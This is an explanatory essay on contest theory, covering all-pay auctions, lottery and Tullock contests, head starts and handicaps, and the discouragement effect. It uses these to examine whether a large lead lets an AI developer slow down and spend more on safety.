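# Unequal contestants, the discouragement effect and the safety value of a large lead

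## Contests between unequal rivals and the argument for a safe lead

Contest theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) defines a contest as a game in which players spend resources that they cannot recover, whether they win or lose, and in which a player's chance of success rises with its own spending relative to everyone else's. Patent races, lawsuits, advertising, sport and war all fit that description, and Konrad (2009) treats them together for that reason in *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests*. The usual account of unequal contests, one of the field's best-known claims, is that a wide gap in strength lowers the effort of both sides. A related argument has entered the debate about advanced AI, where some people hope that a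 developer or a country with a comfortable lead can be more cautious than one with a rival close behind.

*Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2009) opens with an ordinary example of a contest, applying for a research grant. A researcher puts a good deal of time into a proposal and can't recover it whether or not the proposal is funded. The funder has money for only some of the applicants, and good proposals often fail.

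Research and development offers larger cases. The Ansari X Prize promised $10 million for a reusable, privately financed spacecraft that could carry people. According to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, 26 teams together invested over $100 million. IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Upate* reported that the winning team's backer, a company owned by the Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, spent more than twice the prize money. Spending that much could make sense because the prize in contest theory is everything that winning brings, and Richard Branson had just announced that he would license the technology for space tourism.

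Effort is whatever a contestant spends trying to win, such as time, money, engineers or computing capacity. How much effort is worth making depends on the stake, which is the difference between a contestant's payoffs from winning and losing. *An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook, treats the payoff from losing as zero, so the prize equals the stake. This simplification is harmless unless losing has consequences of its own. A scientist who can fall back on a grant worth 40 if she misses one worth 100 has a stake of 60. A firm that gains 100 if it wins and loses 50 if beaten has a stake of 150.

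A model also needs a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. Suppose a favorite values the prize at 100 and an underdog values it at 50, where the favorite is the contestant more likely to win when both choose effort at the same time. The favorite puts in 20 units of effort and the underdog 10. In an all-pay auction the highest effort always wins, so the favorite takes the prize and the underdog gets nothing for its 10 units. In a lottery contest each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if each unit were a ticket in a draw, so the favorite wins with probability two-thirds.

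A family of rules named after the economist Gordon Tullock lies between the lottery and the all-pay auction. These rules raise each contestant's effort to some power, and each contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total. Squaring the efforts gives the favorite an 80% chance in this example, and raising them to the fifth power gives about 97%. As the power grows without limit, the lottery turns into the all-pay auction. The power therefore measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning.

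To predict what contestants will do, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of efforts, one for each contestant, at which no contestant could do better by changing only its own effort. Efforts of 20 and 10 in the lottery contest are not quite an equilibrium. The underdog expects a third of 50, less the 10 it spends, or about 6.67. If it spent 11, it would expect about 6.74. The favorite would also gain a little by increasing its effort slightly.

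### Strength and head starts

Contestants can be unequal because one of them values winning more, as in the example just given. One may face lower costs, like a firm that borrows cheaply. One may be more effective, so that the same effort counts for more. In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) produced this inequality in a laboratory by giving one player two lottery tickets for every point invested and the other player one. A contestant may also start ahead.

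Valuing the prize more, having a lower cost of effort and having more effective effort all affect a contestant's incentives in similar ways. A contestant who values the prize at 50 and has half the cost of effort faces the same choice as one who values it at 100 and has the full cost, since both the value and the cost have been halved. Doubling the effect of each unit of effort likewise halves the cost of reaching any given score. All three are strength advantages because they make each *further* unit of effort less costly, more effective or more worthwhile.

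A head start, by contrast, is a lead added to a contestant's score before any new effort. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) gives the examples of a long-tenured worker who is up for promotion, a politician with an established following, and a firm that begins a research race with more advanced technology.

The grant system that Kirkegaard describes contains both kinds of inequality, one favoring established scholars and the other favoring newcomers. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council based 60% of an applicant's score on past achievements and 40% on the proposed research. For scholars within about five years of their doctorate, it used either that weighting or the reverse, whichever gave the higher score. If an established scholar has a record worth 80 out of 100 and a newcomer has one worth 50, the established scholar gets 48 points from her record. The newcomer,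 if his proposal is better than his record, gets the reversed weighting and only 20 points from his record. But each point of quality he adds to the proposal raises his score by 0.6, compared with 0.4 for her. Kirkegaard remarks that it is unclear whether the rules favor the scholar with the head start or the one whose effort is more effective.

A head start and a higher valuation of the prize affect behavior differently. In the all-pay auctions that Siegel compares, the stronger player wins more often whatever the source of its strength. It also spends more than its rivals if it values the prize more, but less if it has a head start. A head start partly replaces effort, as *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) also notes, whereas a higher valuation is a reason to exert more effort.

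A large enough head start can keep the underdog out of an all-pay auction. If the favorite starts 60 points ahead, the underdog would have to spend more than 60 to win a prize it values at 50, so it stays out and the favorite wins without spending anything. In a lottery contest, the underdog can win without overtaking the favorite. If the favorite has a head start of 30 and adds no effort, an underdog who spends 10 holds a quarter of the tickets, which are worth 12.5 to it, more than it spent.

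In AI, the word "lead" can mean either a head start or a strength advantage. A developer whose best model is six months ahead of its rival's has a head start. A developer with twice its rival's computing capacity has a strength advantage, because it gets more done in each further month of work. One can turn into the other, as when an early discovery makes later research easier, but a prediction about one may not apply to the other.

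### The discouragement story

In the usual account, unequal rivals put in less total effort than equal ones. The underdog sees little chance of winning and cuts back, so the favorite faces weaker opposition and can relax. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

March and Sahm reason that in a lottery contest where one player's effort counts for more, the stronger player can get the same chance of winning with less effort. Each unit of the weaker player's effort adds less to the chance of winning, so the weaker player has less reason to exert effort. In a lottery contest where the favorite values the prize at 100 and the underdog values it at 50, the favorite's best reply to an effort of 10 is about 22. If the underdog drops to 5, the best reply falls to about 17, and the favorite's chance of winning still rises from about 68% to about 78%. The favorite eases off because it is profitable,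 so there is no need to assume complacency.

The argument is less secure for the underdog than for the favorite. A contestant chooses its effort based on how much one more unit would improve its chances, and a poor overall chance does not determine that. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) say that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in contests played once, where a gap between contestants can also raise total effort.

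Most economists who describe the discouragement effect want contestants to try hard, so they conclude that organizers should make contests more even. Golf clubs give weaker players a handicap, and racing authorities put extra weight on favorite horses. But Chowdhury and colleagues point out that where effort means corruption or waste, the case for maximizing it is very doubtful. March and Sahm argue that if the discouragement effect holds in lobbying, drawing attention to the differences between lobbyists should reduce the resources they waste on fighting each other. The safety argument applies the same reasoning to AI, where a large gap between rivals is meant to reduce haste.

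### From a gap to safety

Laid out in full, the argument that a large lead makes AI development safer has three steps.

1. The gap makes the laggard, the contestant behind in a race under way, slow down or give up.
2. The leader responds by easing off.
3. The leader puts the time, money and computing capacity that it frees into safety.

Besides trying harder or trying less, a laggard can take fewer precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies this response with an experiment in which paired participants chose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They did not know how long the race would last. A player two steps behind a safe opponent could draw level after four rounds of unsafe play, and falling behind did push participants toward the unsafe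 choice. The paper attributes this to the dynamics of the race, including fear of being left behind, and finds that it does not require players with a taste for risk. An idealised game cannot show how often companies would do the same, but it does show that a laggard can stay in the race and compete more dangerously.

A leader may not relax even when the rival who is behind gets discouraged. In March and Sahm's experiment, when the prize was large, weaker players invested about a quarter less than players in an even contest, while stronger players invested practically the same amount. They suspect that favorites come to feel they deserve to win and work to avoid the disappointment of losing. Kirkegaard finds on purely theoretical grounds that a contestant whom the rules favor may work harder.

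A leader may also have reasons to hurry that do not involve the laggard. *An Introduction to Contests* mentions contests in which the contestants' investments raise the value of the prize. Commercial AI development is plausibly somewhat like this, since a company can charge more for a better model no matter how far behind its nearest competitor is.

A leader with a head start can slow down even if the laggard does not. A developer six months ahead could spend three months on testing and still finish first. But its lead shrinks while it tests, which limits how long it can test if its rival keeps up its pace. If the rival has slowed down, the same lead leaves more time for testing.

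Contest theory addresses the first two steps, the laggard's response and the leader's. The standard models don't predict how the leader will use the freed resources, because they treat effort as a single quantity and let each contestant keep whatever it doesn't spend. The favorite that cuts its effort from 22 to 17 gains the 5 it saves, on top of its better chance of winning. It might spend the 5 on safety, pay it out to shareholders, or put it into another product.

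The third step therefore needs a model in which speed and safety compete for the same resources. An early example is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. Economists have since built others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold, and a disaster would strike both. In that model, the firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. The leader's conduct therefore depends on how dangerous it believes the technology to be, and not just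 on the size of its lead.

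## Effort of favorites and underdogs in all-pay auctions and lotteries

Economists can calculate how hard a favorite and an underdog will try in an all-pay auction or a lottery contest when both choose their efforts at the same time. The results bear on the first two steps of the safety argument, in which the laggard gives up and the leader eases off. In both contests, a favorite tries less hard when its rival becomes weaker, but it may try as hard as before, or harder, when it becomes stronger itself.

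### The all-pay auction

Suppose again that the favorite values the prize at 100, the underdog values it at 50, and the highest effort wins. No fixed pair of efforts is stable. If the favorite spends 20 and the underdog 10, the underdog loses its 10 and would do better to spend 21 and win the prize. The favorite would then prefer to spend 22. They could keep outbidding each other until their efforts neared 50, when winning would no longer be worth the effort to the underdog and it would do better to spend nothing. The favorite would then need only a token effort, but the underdog could beat that by spending a little more, and the outbidding would start again.

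This auction has an equilibrium in which each contestant picks its effort at random so that the other can't predict it, much as soccer players vary the direction of their penalty kicks. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that there is no equilibrium in which each contestant settles on a definite effort.

We can work out the pattern of the random efforts because a contestant is willing to choose at random among several efforts only if they all give it the same expected payoff. Otherwise it would choose the best one. The underdog never spends more than 50, because it would then lose money even if it won. The favorite can therefore guarantee itself a profit of about 50 by spending slightly more than 50, and it never needs to spend more than that.

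If the underdog spends *x*, it wins whenever the favorite spends less, so its expected payoff is 50 times the chance of winning, minus *x*. In equilibrium the underdog sometimes spends nothing and earns nothing, so any other amount it spends must also earn it nothing on average. The chance that the favorite spends less than *x* must therefore be *x*/50. This means the favorite's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50, and it averages 25.

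The same reasoning gives the underdog's effort. The favorite's expected payoff from spending *x* is 100 times the chance that the underdog spends less, minus *x*, and this must equal the 50 that the favorite can guarantee itself. The chance that the underdog spends less than *x* is therefore (50 + *x*)/100. This chance is about one-half even when *x* is almost zero, so the underdog spends nothing half the time. Otherwise, its effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50, which brings its average effort across both cases to 12.5.

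For any two values, with v₁ for the favorite and v₂ for the underdog, the results are:

- The favorite's average effort is v₂/2.
- The underdog's average effort is v₂²/(2v₁).
- The underdog spends nothing with probability 1 − v₂/v₁.

Baye and colleagues credit this equilibrium to Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989), a study of lobbying when politicians hand out something valuable.

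If both contestants value the prize at 100, each spends 50 on average and neither expects a profit. If the underdog values it at only 50, the favorite's average effort falls to 25 and the underdog's to 12.5. The favorite then wins three-quarters of the time and expects a profit of 50. The fall in the favorite's effort is consistent with the usual account.

The discouraged underdog cuts back by staying out half the time, and the favorite can't tell beforehand whether it will face a rival. When the underdog does compete, it spends 25 on average, the same as the favorite. A third contestant who valued the prize at 40 would never compete. Hillman and Riley use this reluctance to take part to explain why few groups lobby actively for a political prize and why they spend little compared with what it is worth.

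Adding another underdog of the same strength does not make the favorite work harder. If two underdogs each value the prize at 50, there are many equilibria, which differ in how active each underdog is. By the formulas Baye and colleagues derive, the favorite's average effort is between 22.4 and 25, and it reaches 25 only when one of the underdogs stays out. The favorite's expected profit is 50 in every equilibrium, because it can secure the prize by spending just over 50.

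### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest, each contestant chooses a definite effort, e₁ for the favorite and e₂ for the underdog. The favorite wins with probability e₁/(e₁ + e₂), so its expected payoff is v₁e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − e₁.

A little more effort raises the favorite's chance of winning at a rate of e₂/(e₁ + e₂)² per unit. Multiplying that by v₁ gives what the extra effort is worth to the favorite. It pays the favorite to keep adding effort as long as this is more than the cost, which is 1 per unit, so the favorite stops when

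v₁e₂/(e₁ + e₂)² = 1.

The underdog stops when v₂e₁/(e₁ + e₂)² = 1. Since both expressions equal 1, v₁e₂ must equal v₂e₁, which means that the contestants' efforts are in the same proportion as their values. Putting that proportion back into either condition gives:

- Favorite's effort = v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)²
- Underdog's effort = v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)²

When the favorite values the prize at 100 and the underdog at 50, the favorite spends 22.2 and the underdog 11.1. If both valued the prize at 100, each would spend 25. The underdog wins a third of the time and expects a profit of about 5.6, so it always takes part.

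Both contestants have cut back again, but the favorite only slightly. Halving the underdog's value reduces the favorite's effort by a ninth in the lottery, compared with a half in the all-pay auction. If the underdog's value falls only from 100 to 90, the favorite's effort in the lottery falls from 25 to 24.9. It doesn't drop to 16 until the underdog's value falls to 25.

The favorite responds little to a weaker rival because two effects on its incentives oppose each other. When the underdog buys fewer tickets, it has a smaller chance of winning for the favorite to take away, which weakens the favorite's incentive to buy more. But the draw is also smaller, so each extra ticket is a larger share of it, which strengthens that incentive. The two effects nearly cancel when the contestants are almost equal, and the first outweighs the second only as the gap grows.

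How much a leader relaxes therefore depends heavily on how decisive the contest is. Decisiveness also affects total effort. The formulas in *A Nested Contest* (Amegashie, 2012) imply that the all-pay auction produces more total effort than the lottery unless the favorite values the prize at more than about 2.4 times what the underdog does. If the favorite values the prize at 100 and the underdog at 50, total effort is 37.5 in the all-pay auction and 33.3 in the lottery.

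Amegashie shows that when a contest combines an all-pay auction with a lottery, total effort may not fall between the totals that the two would produce separately. In his model, one of two judges awards the prize, and the contestants don't know which. One judge always picks the contestant who has made more effort, as in an all-pay auction, while the other is as unpredictable as a lottery. The model was partly inspired by a figure skating reform that left skaters unsure which judges' marks would count. The reform followed a judging controversy at the 2002 Winter Olympics.

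If there is a 5% chance of getting the exacting judge and the contestants value the prize at 100 and 50, there is an equilibrium in which the favorite spends 21.1 and the underdog 10.6. The total, 31.7, is lower than in either contest alone. The favorite already has the exacting judge's vote because it is ahead, so extra effort gains it nothing there. The underdog would have to double its effort to win that vote, which isn't worth it for a 5% chance, so both compete only for the other 95%.

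### When the favorite's effort is more effective

So far the contestants have differed in how much they value the prize. If both instead value it at 100 but the favorite's effort counts double, the favorite's chance of winning is 2e₁/(2e₁ + e₂).

The value of a little more effort is now 100 × 2e₂/(2e₁ + e₂)² for the favorite and 100 × 2e₁/(2e₁ + e₂)² for the underdog. Both must equal the cost of 1, so the contestants spend the same amount. In March and Sahm's general formula, each spends the prize multiplied by η/(1 + η)², where η is how many times as effective the favorite's effort is as the underdog's. Each spends 25 in an even contest, which is the most the formula allows, 22.2 when η is 2, and 16 when η is 4.

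This is the clearest case of the usual account, because the gap makes both contestants cut back by the same amount. But the favorite still progresses faster than it would in the even contest. Each unit it spends is worth two of the underdog's, so its 22.2 units are equivalent to 44.4, compared with 25 in the even contest. A more productive AI developer could likewise spend less on the race, which would free resources for safety, and still build more capable systems sooner. That counts as easing off if the danger comes from too little spending on safety, but not if it comes from advancing too fast.

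### A weaker underdog or a stronger favorite

In the example at the start of this section, the underdog's value fell from 100 to 50. The same two-to-one gap opens if the underdog's value stays at 100 and the favorite's rises to 200. The table compares average effort in these contests and in the contest where the favorite's effort counts double.

| Contest | Lottery: favorite | Lottery: underdog | Lottery: total | All-pay auction: favorite | All-pay auction: underdog | All-pay auction: total |
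|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: both value the prize at 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weaker underdog: values of 100 and 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| More effective favorite: both values 100, favorite's effort counts double | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Favorite with more to gain: values of 200 and 100 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

In all three uneven contests, the favorite's chance of winning is two-thirds in the lottery and three-quarters in the all-pay auction, but its effort varies. When the favorite's own value rises to 200, its effort in the lottery rises from 25 in the even contest to 44.4. The underdog's effort falls only slightly, from 25 to 22.2, so total effort rises from 50 to 66.7. In the all-pay auction, the favorite still spends 50 and only the underdog cuts back.

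The more a contestant values the prize, the more any increase in its chance of winning is worth. In a lottery, no amount of effort makes victory certain, so the favorite can always improve its chance by exerting more. If it valued the prize at 1,000, it would exert an effort of 82.6 against an underdog that valued it at 100. In an all-pay auction, the underdog will never exert more than 100, so the favorite has no reason to exceed that. The favorite's average effort stays at 50 however much it values the prize, because it must vary its effort so that the underdog can expect no gain from competing, and that depends only on the underdog's value.

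A stronger leader therefore will not necessarily relax. If a developer pulls ahead because investors or customers have made winning worth more to it, these models give no reason to expect it to slow down, even if its rivals become discouraged. They give more support to the safety argument when the leader's stake is unchanged and the gap opened because its rival now has less to gain.

### Drugov and Ryvkin's critique

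In a 2020 working paper, Drugov and Ryvkin tested the discouragement effect, the claim that inequality lowers total effort, across the common models of one-shot contests in which luck has some influence. The version published in the *Review of Economic Design* in 2025 has a milder abstract than the working paper, describing the effect as "not as generic and robust as often implied".

Contestants become more unequal if the stronger one becomes stronger, the weaker one becomes weaker, or both. But total effort may respond differently to each change, as the table shows for the lottery.

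Drugov and Ryvkin call a contestant's strength its type and divide the models into two classes, based on what happens when two equal contestants both become stronger by the same amount. If their efforts don't change, the model has *relative types*, because only the comparison between the contestants matters. A lottery has relative types when strength means effectiveness. If every unit either contestant spends counts double, each still holds half the tickets and spends 25.

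If the efforts do change, the model has *absolute types*. The value of the prize is an example, because two contestants who value it at 100 spend 25 each in a lottery, while two who value it at 200 spend 50 each.

#### Absolute types

With absolute types, changing one contestant's strength changes both the gap between the contestants and their average strength. Raising the favorite's value from 100 to 200, for example, makes the lottery less equal but also raises the average value. The higher total effort could be due to either change.

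To separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the average, we need to widen the gap while holding the average constant, but there are many kinds of average. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that in every model of this class, total effort depends on the contestants' strengths only through one average. In the lottery it is the harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller value than the ordinary average does, and total effort is half the harmonic mean of the two values. For values of 100 and 50, the harmonic mean is 66.7, so the contestants together spend 33.3, the same as two contestants who each valued the prize at 66.7.

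Suppose two contestants start equal and end up with values of 100 and 50. Total effort falls from 37.5 to 33.3 if both started at 75, which keeps the ordinary average the same, but rises from 30 to 33.3 if both started at 60. In both cases, one contestant's value has risen and the other's has fallen. Drugov and Ryvkin show that for all the commonly used averages, there is a way of widening the gap that lowers total effort and another that raises it.

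Drugov and Ryvkin quote a 2015 survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta that had already allowed for this problem. It reports that greater inequality lowers total effort when "appropriately normalized depending on the contest". The critique is largely about how much the result depends on that qualification.

For the safety argument, total effort can be misleading even when it falls. Two contestants who value the prize at 75 each spend 18.75 in a lottery. When their values change to 100 and 50, total effort falls but the favorite's effort rises to 22.2. The favorite's effort would have fallen only if both had initially valued the prize at more than about 89. In a lottery, then, the leader eases off only if nearly all of the change comes from the underdog becoming weaker.

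#### Relative types

Models with relative types make it easier to isolate the effect of inequality. In these models, effort in an even contest is the same however strong the two contestants are, so any departure from that level must come from the gap in their strength. Drugov and Ryvkin still find that inequality can raise or lower total effort.

Their example of an increase is a tournament in which each player's output is its effort plus some luck, and the higher output wins a prize worth 1. The cost of effort is half its square, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the players' types are t₁ and t₂, the stronger player's advantage multiplies the effect of its own effort by t₁/t₂ and divides the effect of its rival's effort by the same ratio. Luck is distributed so that each extra unit of output adds the same amount to a player's chance of winning, whether the player is ahead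 or behind.

A player stops adding effort when the cost of another unit equals what it adds to the chance of winning. The favorite's effort is therefore t₁/t₂, the underdog's is t₂/t₁, and the total is

t₁/t₂ + t₂/t₁.

The total is 2 when the players are equal and higher when they differ, because the sum of a positive number and its reciprocal is more than 2 unless the number is 1. The favorite has no reason to reduce its effort as it pulls ahead, since extra output remains just as useful to it.

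The example works only if both players stay in the contest, which Drugov and Ryvkin assume. With their numbers, even equal players only break even, because each has an effort cost of a half and a half chance of winning 1. A slightly weaker player would rather make no effort. The result therefore needs a contest with plenty of luck. Doubling the range of the luck solves the problem and still gives an increase in total effort. With t₁/t₂ at 1.4, the favorite's effort then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the underdog's falls from 0.5 to about 0.36, and total effort rises by about 6%.

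Drugov and Ryvkin also find that the usual explanation for the discouragement effect can fail even when its prediction holds. In most models with relative types, when a small gap opens between equal players, their efforts move in opposite directions. In one of their examples, the favorite's effort is √(1 + d) and the underdog's is √(1 − d), where d is the gap between them. As the gap grows, the favorite works harder, but the underdog cuts back by more, so total effort falls as the discouragement effect predicts.

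According to Drugov and Ryvkin, the lottery with unequal effectiveness is the only frequently used model that fully fits the usual account. The two players' efforts are always equal in this model, so they must fall together. A well-known tournament model by Lazear and Rosen also behaves this way when the stronger player gets a fixed bonus added to its output. They consider the two essentially the same model, because a lottery is equivalent to a tournament with a particular pattern of luck, in which making a player's effort count double is the same as giving that player a fixed bonus.

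The lottery also fits, but only when the gap comes from lowering the underdog's value. Both contestants spend less at values of 100 and 50 than at 100 and 100. At 200 and 100, the underdog still spends less than at 100 and 100, but the favorite spends more and total spending rises.

Drugov and Ryvkin do not argue against making real contests more even. The one model that fits the usual story may happen to describe reality well, and people may be discouraged for psychological reasons that standard models leave out. Their results apply only to contests in which both sides choose their efforts once and at the same time. The order of moves can change the outcome, as can a lead built up over several stages.

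### What survives of the effect

Drugov and Ryvkin's analysis does not cover the all-pay auction, because contestants in that auction choose their efforts at random. Yet the all-pay auction provides the best support for the claim that inequality between contestants reduces total effort. With two contestants, expected total effort is v₂/2 + v₂²/(2v₁), so it falls whether the gap widens because the underdog's value, v₂, falls or because the favorite's value, v₁, rises. In the second case, the whole reduction comes from the underdog.

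Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, partly defends the usual story for contests that involve luck. He studies a large family of contests in which the best performance wins and performance depends on both effort and luck. The main condition is that extra effort does little to help a contestant who is barely trying reach a very high standard, and does more for one who is already working hard. The lottery and the standard tournaments belong to this family.

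When two contestants can achieve the same range of performances, though perhaps at different costs, Kirkegaard finds that the favorite and the underdog respond to each other in opposite ways. The favorite works harder when the underdog does, and eases off when the underdog eases off. The underdog cuts back when the favorite works harder. Three results follow:

- If the underdog becomes weaker, both contestants make less effort.
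- If the favorite becomes stronger, it works harder, the underdog cuts back, and the favorite wins more often.
- A contestant whose own strength is fixed works hardest against an equal.

A lottery example illustrates the last of these results. A contestant that values the prize at 100 spends 25 against a rival that also values it at 100. It spends 22.2 against a rival that values the prize at 50, because it can relax, and also 22.2 against one that values the prize at 200, because it is discouraged.

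So the discouragement effect holds as a claim about how a contestant responds to a change in its opponent. A leader whose own position hasn't changed will ease off if its rival becomes weaker. But the claim can't be extended to gaps in general, because a gap can also widen through a change in the leader. Kirkegaard agrees with Drugov and Ryvkin that there is no robust result for total effort. His results give the direction of each response but not its size, which can be tiny, as it was when the underdog's value in the lottery fell from 100 to 90.

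Kirkegaard concludes that an organizer can get more effort from both contestants by promising the underdog a bonus for winning. Someone who wanted less effort, as in the safety argument, would reduce what the underdog stands to gain. Reducing what the favorite stands to gain would make the favorite ease off, but the underdog would work harder.

These results are less certain to hold when contestants differ in how their efforts turn into performance. For example, one product developer may get more variable results than another by taking more unusual approaches. *Simple equilibria in general contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2022) studies contestants who have the same values and costs but face different patterns of luck, and finds that greater inequality of this kind can increase effort. The favorite and the underdog make the same effort in the paper's two-player contests, but Kirkegaard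 shows that their efforts can differ when luck enters in more than one way.

With such differences, a favorite does not necessarily ease off when its rival does. Kirkegaard finds that it still will if it is more productive than the underdog, is more responsive to extra effort, and has at least as much to gain from winning. He also constructs an unusual contest that violates his main condition, in which the favorite works harder when the underdog eases off.

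## Head starts and handicaps as tools of contest design

An organizer who wants to counter the discouragement effect can favor the underdog in the rule for deciding who wins. The organizer can give the underdog a head start or use a handicap, which multiplies one contestant's effort by some factor. Economists have worked out which of these rules draw the most effort from unequal contestants. Someone who wants less racing can use the same calculations to see which rules to avoid.

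### Counting the underdog's effort double

Suppose again that the favorite values the prize at 100 and the underdog at 50, but each unit of the underdog's effort now counts as two tickets in the lottery. The favorite's chance of winning becomes e₁/(e₁ + 2e₂). The marginal value of effort is 100 × 2e₂/(e₁ + 2e₂)² for the favorite and 50 × 2e₁/(e₁ + 2e₂)² for the underdog. Both must equal 1, the cost of a unit of effort, so the favorite still exerts twice as much effort as the underdog, but each now holds half the tickets. The favorite exerts 25 units and the underdog 12.5, which raises total effort from 33.3 to 37.5.

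In the all-pay auction, the same handicap means that the favorite has to spend more than twice what the underdog spends to win. An underdog willing to spend up to 50 can reach a score of 100, the same as a favorite willing to spend up to 100. Both therefore choose scores as equal contestants would, with every score between 0 and 100 equally likely. Each contestant's score averages 50, for which the favorite spends 50 and the underdog 25. Total effort doubles from 37.5 to 75.

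The gains differ because the contestants' profits differ. Total effort equals the average value of the prize to its winner, minus those profits.

| Contest | Average value of the prize to the winner | Contestants' profits | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no handicap | 83.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Lottery, underdog's effort counts double | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| All-pay auction, no handicap | 87.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
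| All-pay auction, underdog's effort counts double | 75 | 0 | 75 |

In the all-pay auction, the favorite made a profit of 50 only because the underdog was unwilling to spend more than 50. The handicap removes that limit and so eliminates the profit. In the lottery, luck weakens the incentive to spend even between equals, so together the contestants keep half the prize's value.

Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan show in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests* that the best multiplier in both contests is the ratio of the two values, which is 2 here. Raising it further reduces spending. If the underdog's effort counted four times, both contestants would spend exactly what they spent with no handicap, although the underdog would now be more likely to win.

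They also let the organizer choose how decisive the contest is. With a power of 2 and the best handicap, a Tullock contest produces a total effort of 75, as much as the all-pay auction with its best handicap. If the organizer has to treat the contestants alike, some power below 2 always produces more effort than the all-pay auction. By their formulas, the best power at values of 100 and 50 is then about 1.38. The favorite spends 27.7 and the underdog 13.9, for a total of 41.6, which is more than in either the lottery or the all-pay auction. Without a handicap, then, making a contest more decisive raises effort at first but eventually lowers it.

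Complete leveling isn't always best, either. *Discrimination in Contests*, by Mealem and Nitzan, considers an organizer who taxes the favorite's prize and uses the money to top up the underdog's, balancing the budget on average. The organizer should make the two prizes equal in the all-pay auction but leave a gap in the lottery, with prizes of about 83 and 70 in this example. Because the favorite wins more often, the tax raises enough for the two prizes to add up to more than 150. Total effort is about 38, slightly more than equal prizes would produce.

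### A head start for the leader

Suppose both contestants value the prize at 100 and the highest score wins, but the leader starts 40 points ahead. The laggard must spend more than 40 to have any chance and never spends more than 100. The leader can therefore secure the prize by adding about 60, for a profit of 40.

If the laggard spends *x*, somewhere between 40 and 100, it wins whenever the leader's score is below *x*. The laggard's expected profit in equilibrium is zero, so the probability that the leader's score is below *x* must be *x*/100. That probability is already 0.4 when *x* is barely above 40, so the leader makes no new effort with probability 0.4. Otherwise, the leader's new effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60. The leader spends 30 on average when it spends anything, and 18 overall.

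The leader must expect a profit of 40 from every score it might choose. To reach a score of *s* it spends *s* − 40, so 100 times the chance that the laggard scores less than *s*, minus (*s* − 40), must equal 40. That chance is therefore *s*/100. The laggard stays out with probability 0.4 and otherwise spends between 40 and 100. Its spending averages 70 when it competes and 42 overall.

For a prize worth V to both contestants and a head start of h, the results are:

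- Leader's average new effort = (V − h)²/(2V)
- Laggard's average effort = (V² − h²)/(2V)
- Total effort = V − h

*Asymmetric Contests with Head Starts and Nonmonotonic Costs* (Siegel, 2014) gives a procedure for finding the equilibrium of such contests, including ones with several prizes. With a prize worth 100, the two-player formulas give the following efforts.

| Head start | Leader's new effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning |
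|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 40.5 | 49.5 | 90 | 50.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 42 | 60 | 58% |
| 80 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

When the leader gets a small head start, it reduces its effort by almost as much. With a 10-point head start, the leader cuts its effort by 9.5, the laggard cuts its effort by only 0.5, and the leader's chance of winning barely changes.

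A head start is the clearest case in which a lead lets the leader reduce its effort. A head start of 40 cuts the leader's effort from 50 to 18, whereas a favorite that comes to value the prize more keeps up its effort in the all-pay auction and raises it in the lottery.

Here the leader eases off mainly because it has less ground to cover, whereas in the usual safety argument it does so because the laggard has given up. The laggard may even be a more determined rival than before. When it competes, it spends 70 on average, compared with 50 in the even contest, because anything below 40 would be wasted. It wins 42% of the time. If laggards in a hurry also take fewer precautions, the laggard could become more dangerous while the leader eases off.

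The average winning score rises from 66.7 in the even contest to 68.8 when the leader starts 40 points ahead, because those points count toward it. A head start of this size therefore gives no protection against a danger that grows as the winning system becomes more advanced.

In a lottery, a head start reduces the leader's effort more and may not change the laggard's at all. Mealem and Nitzan explain that free tickets replace bought ones one for one. When both contestants value the prize at 100, each wants to hold 25 tickets. A leader with 15 free tickets buys 10 more, the laggard still buys 25, and their chances stay equal. A leader with 40 free tickets already has more than it wants, so it buys none. The laggard then buys about 23 and wins 37% of the time.

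When there are several prizes, a head start can also change whom the others compete against. Suppose three contestants have head starts of 80, 50 and 0 and compete for two prizes worth 100 each. The two who are behind can compete with the leader by aiming above 80, or with each other for one prize by aiming between 50 and about 55. Siegel calls these the major and minor leagues. If the leader's head start were 75 or less, the minor league would disappear, and the last contestant would either stay out or make an all-out effort.

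### A head start for the underdog

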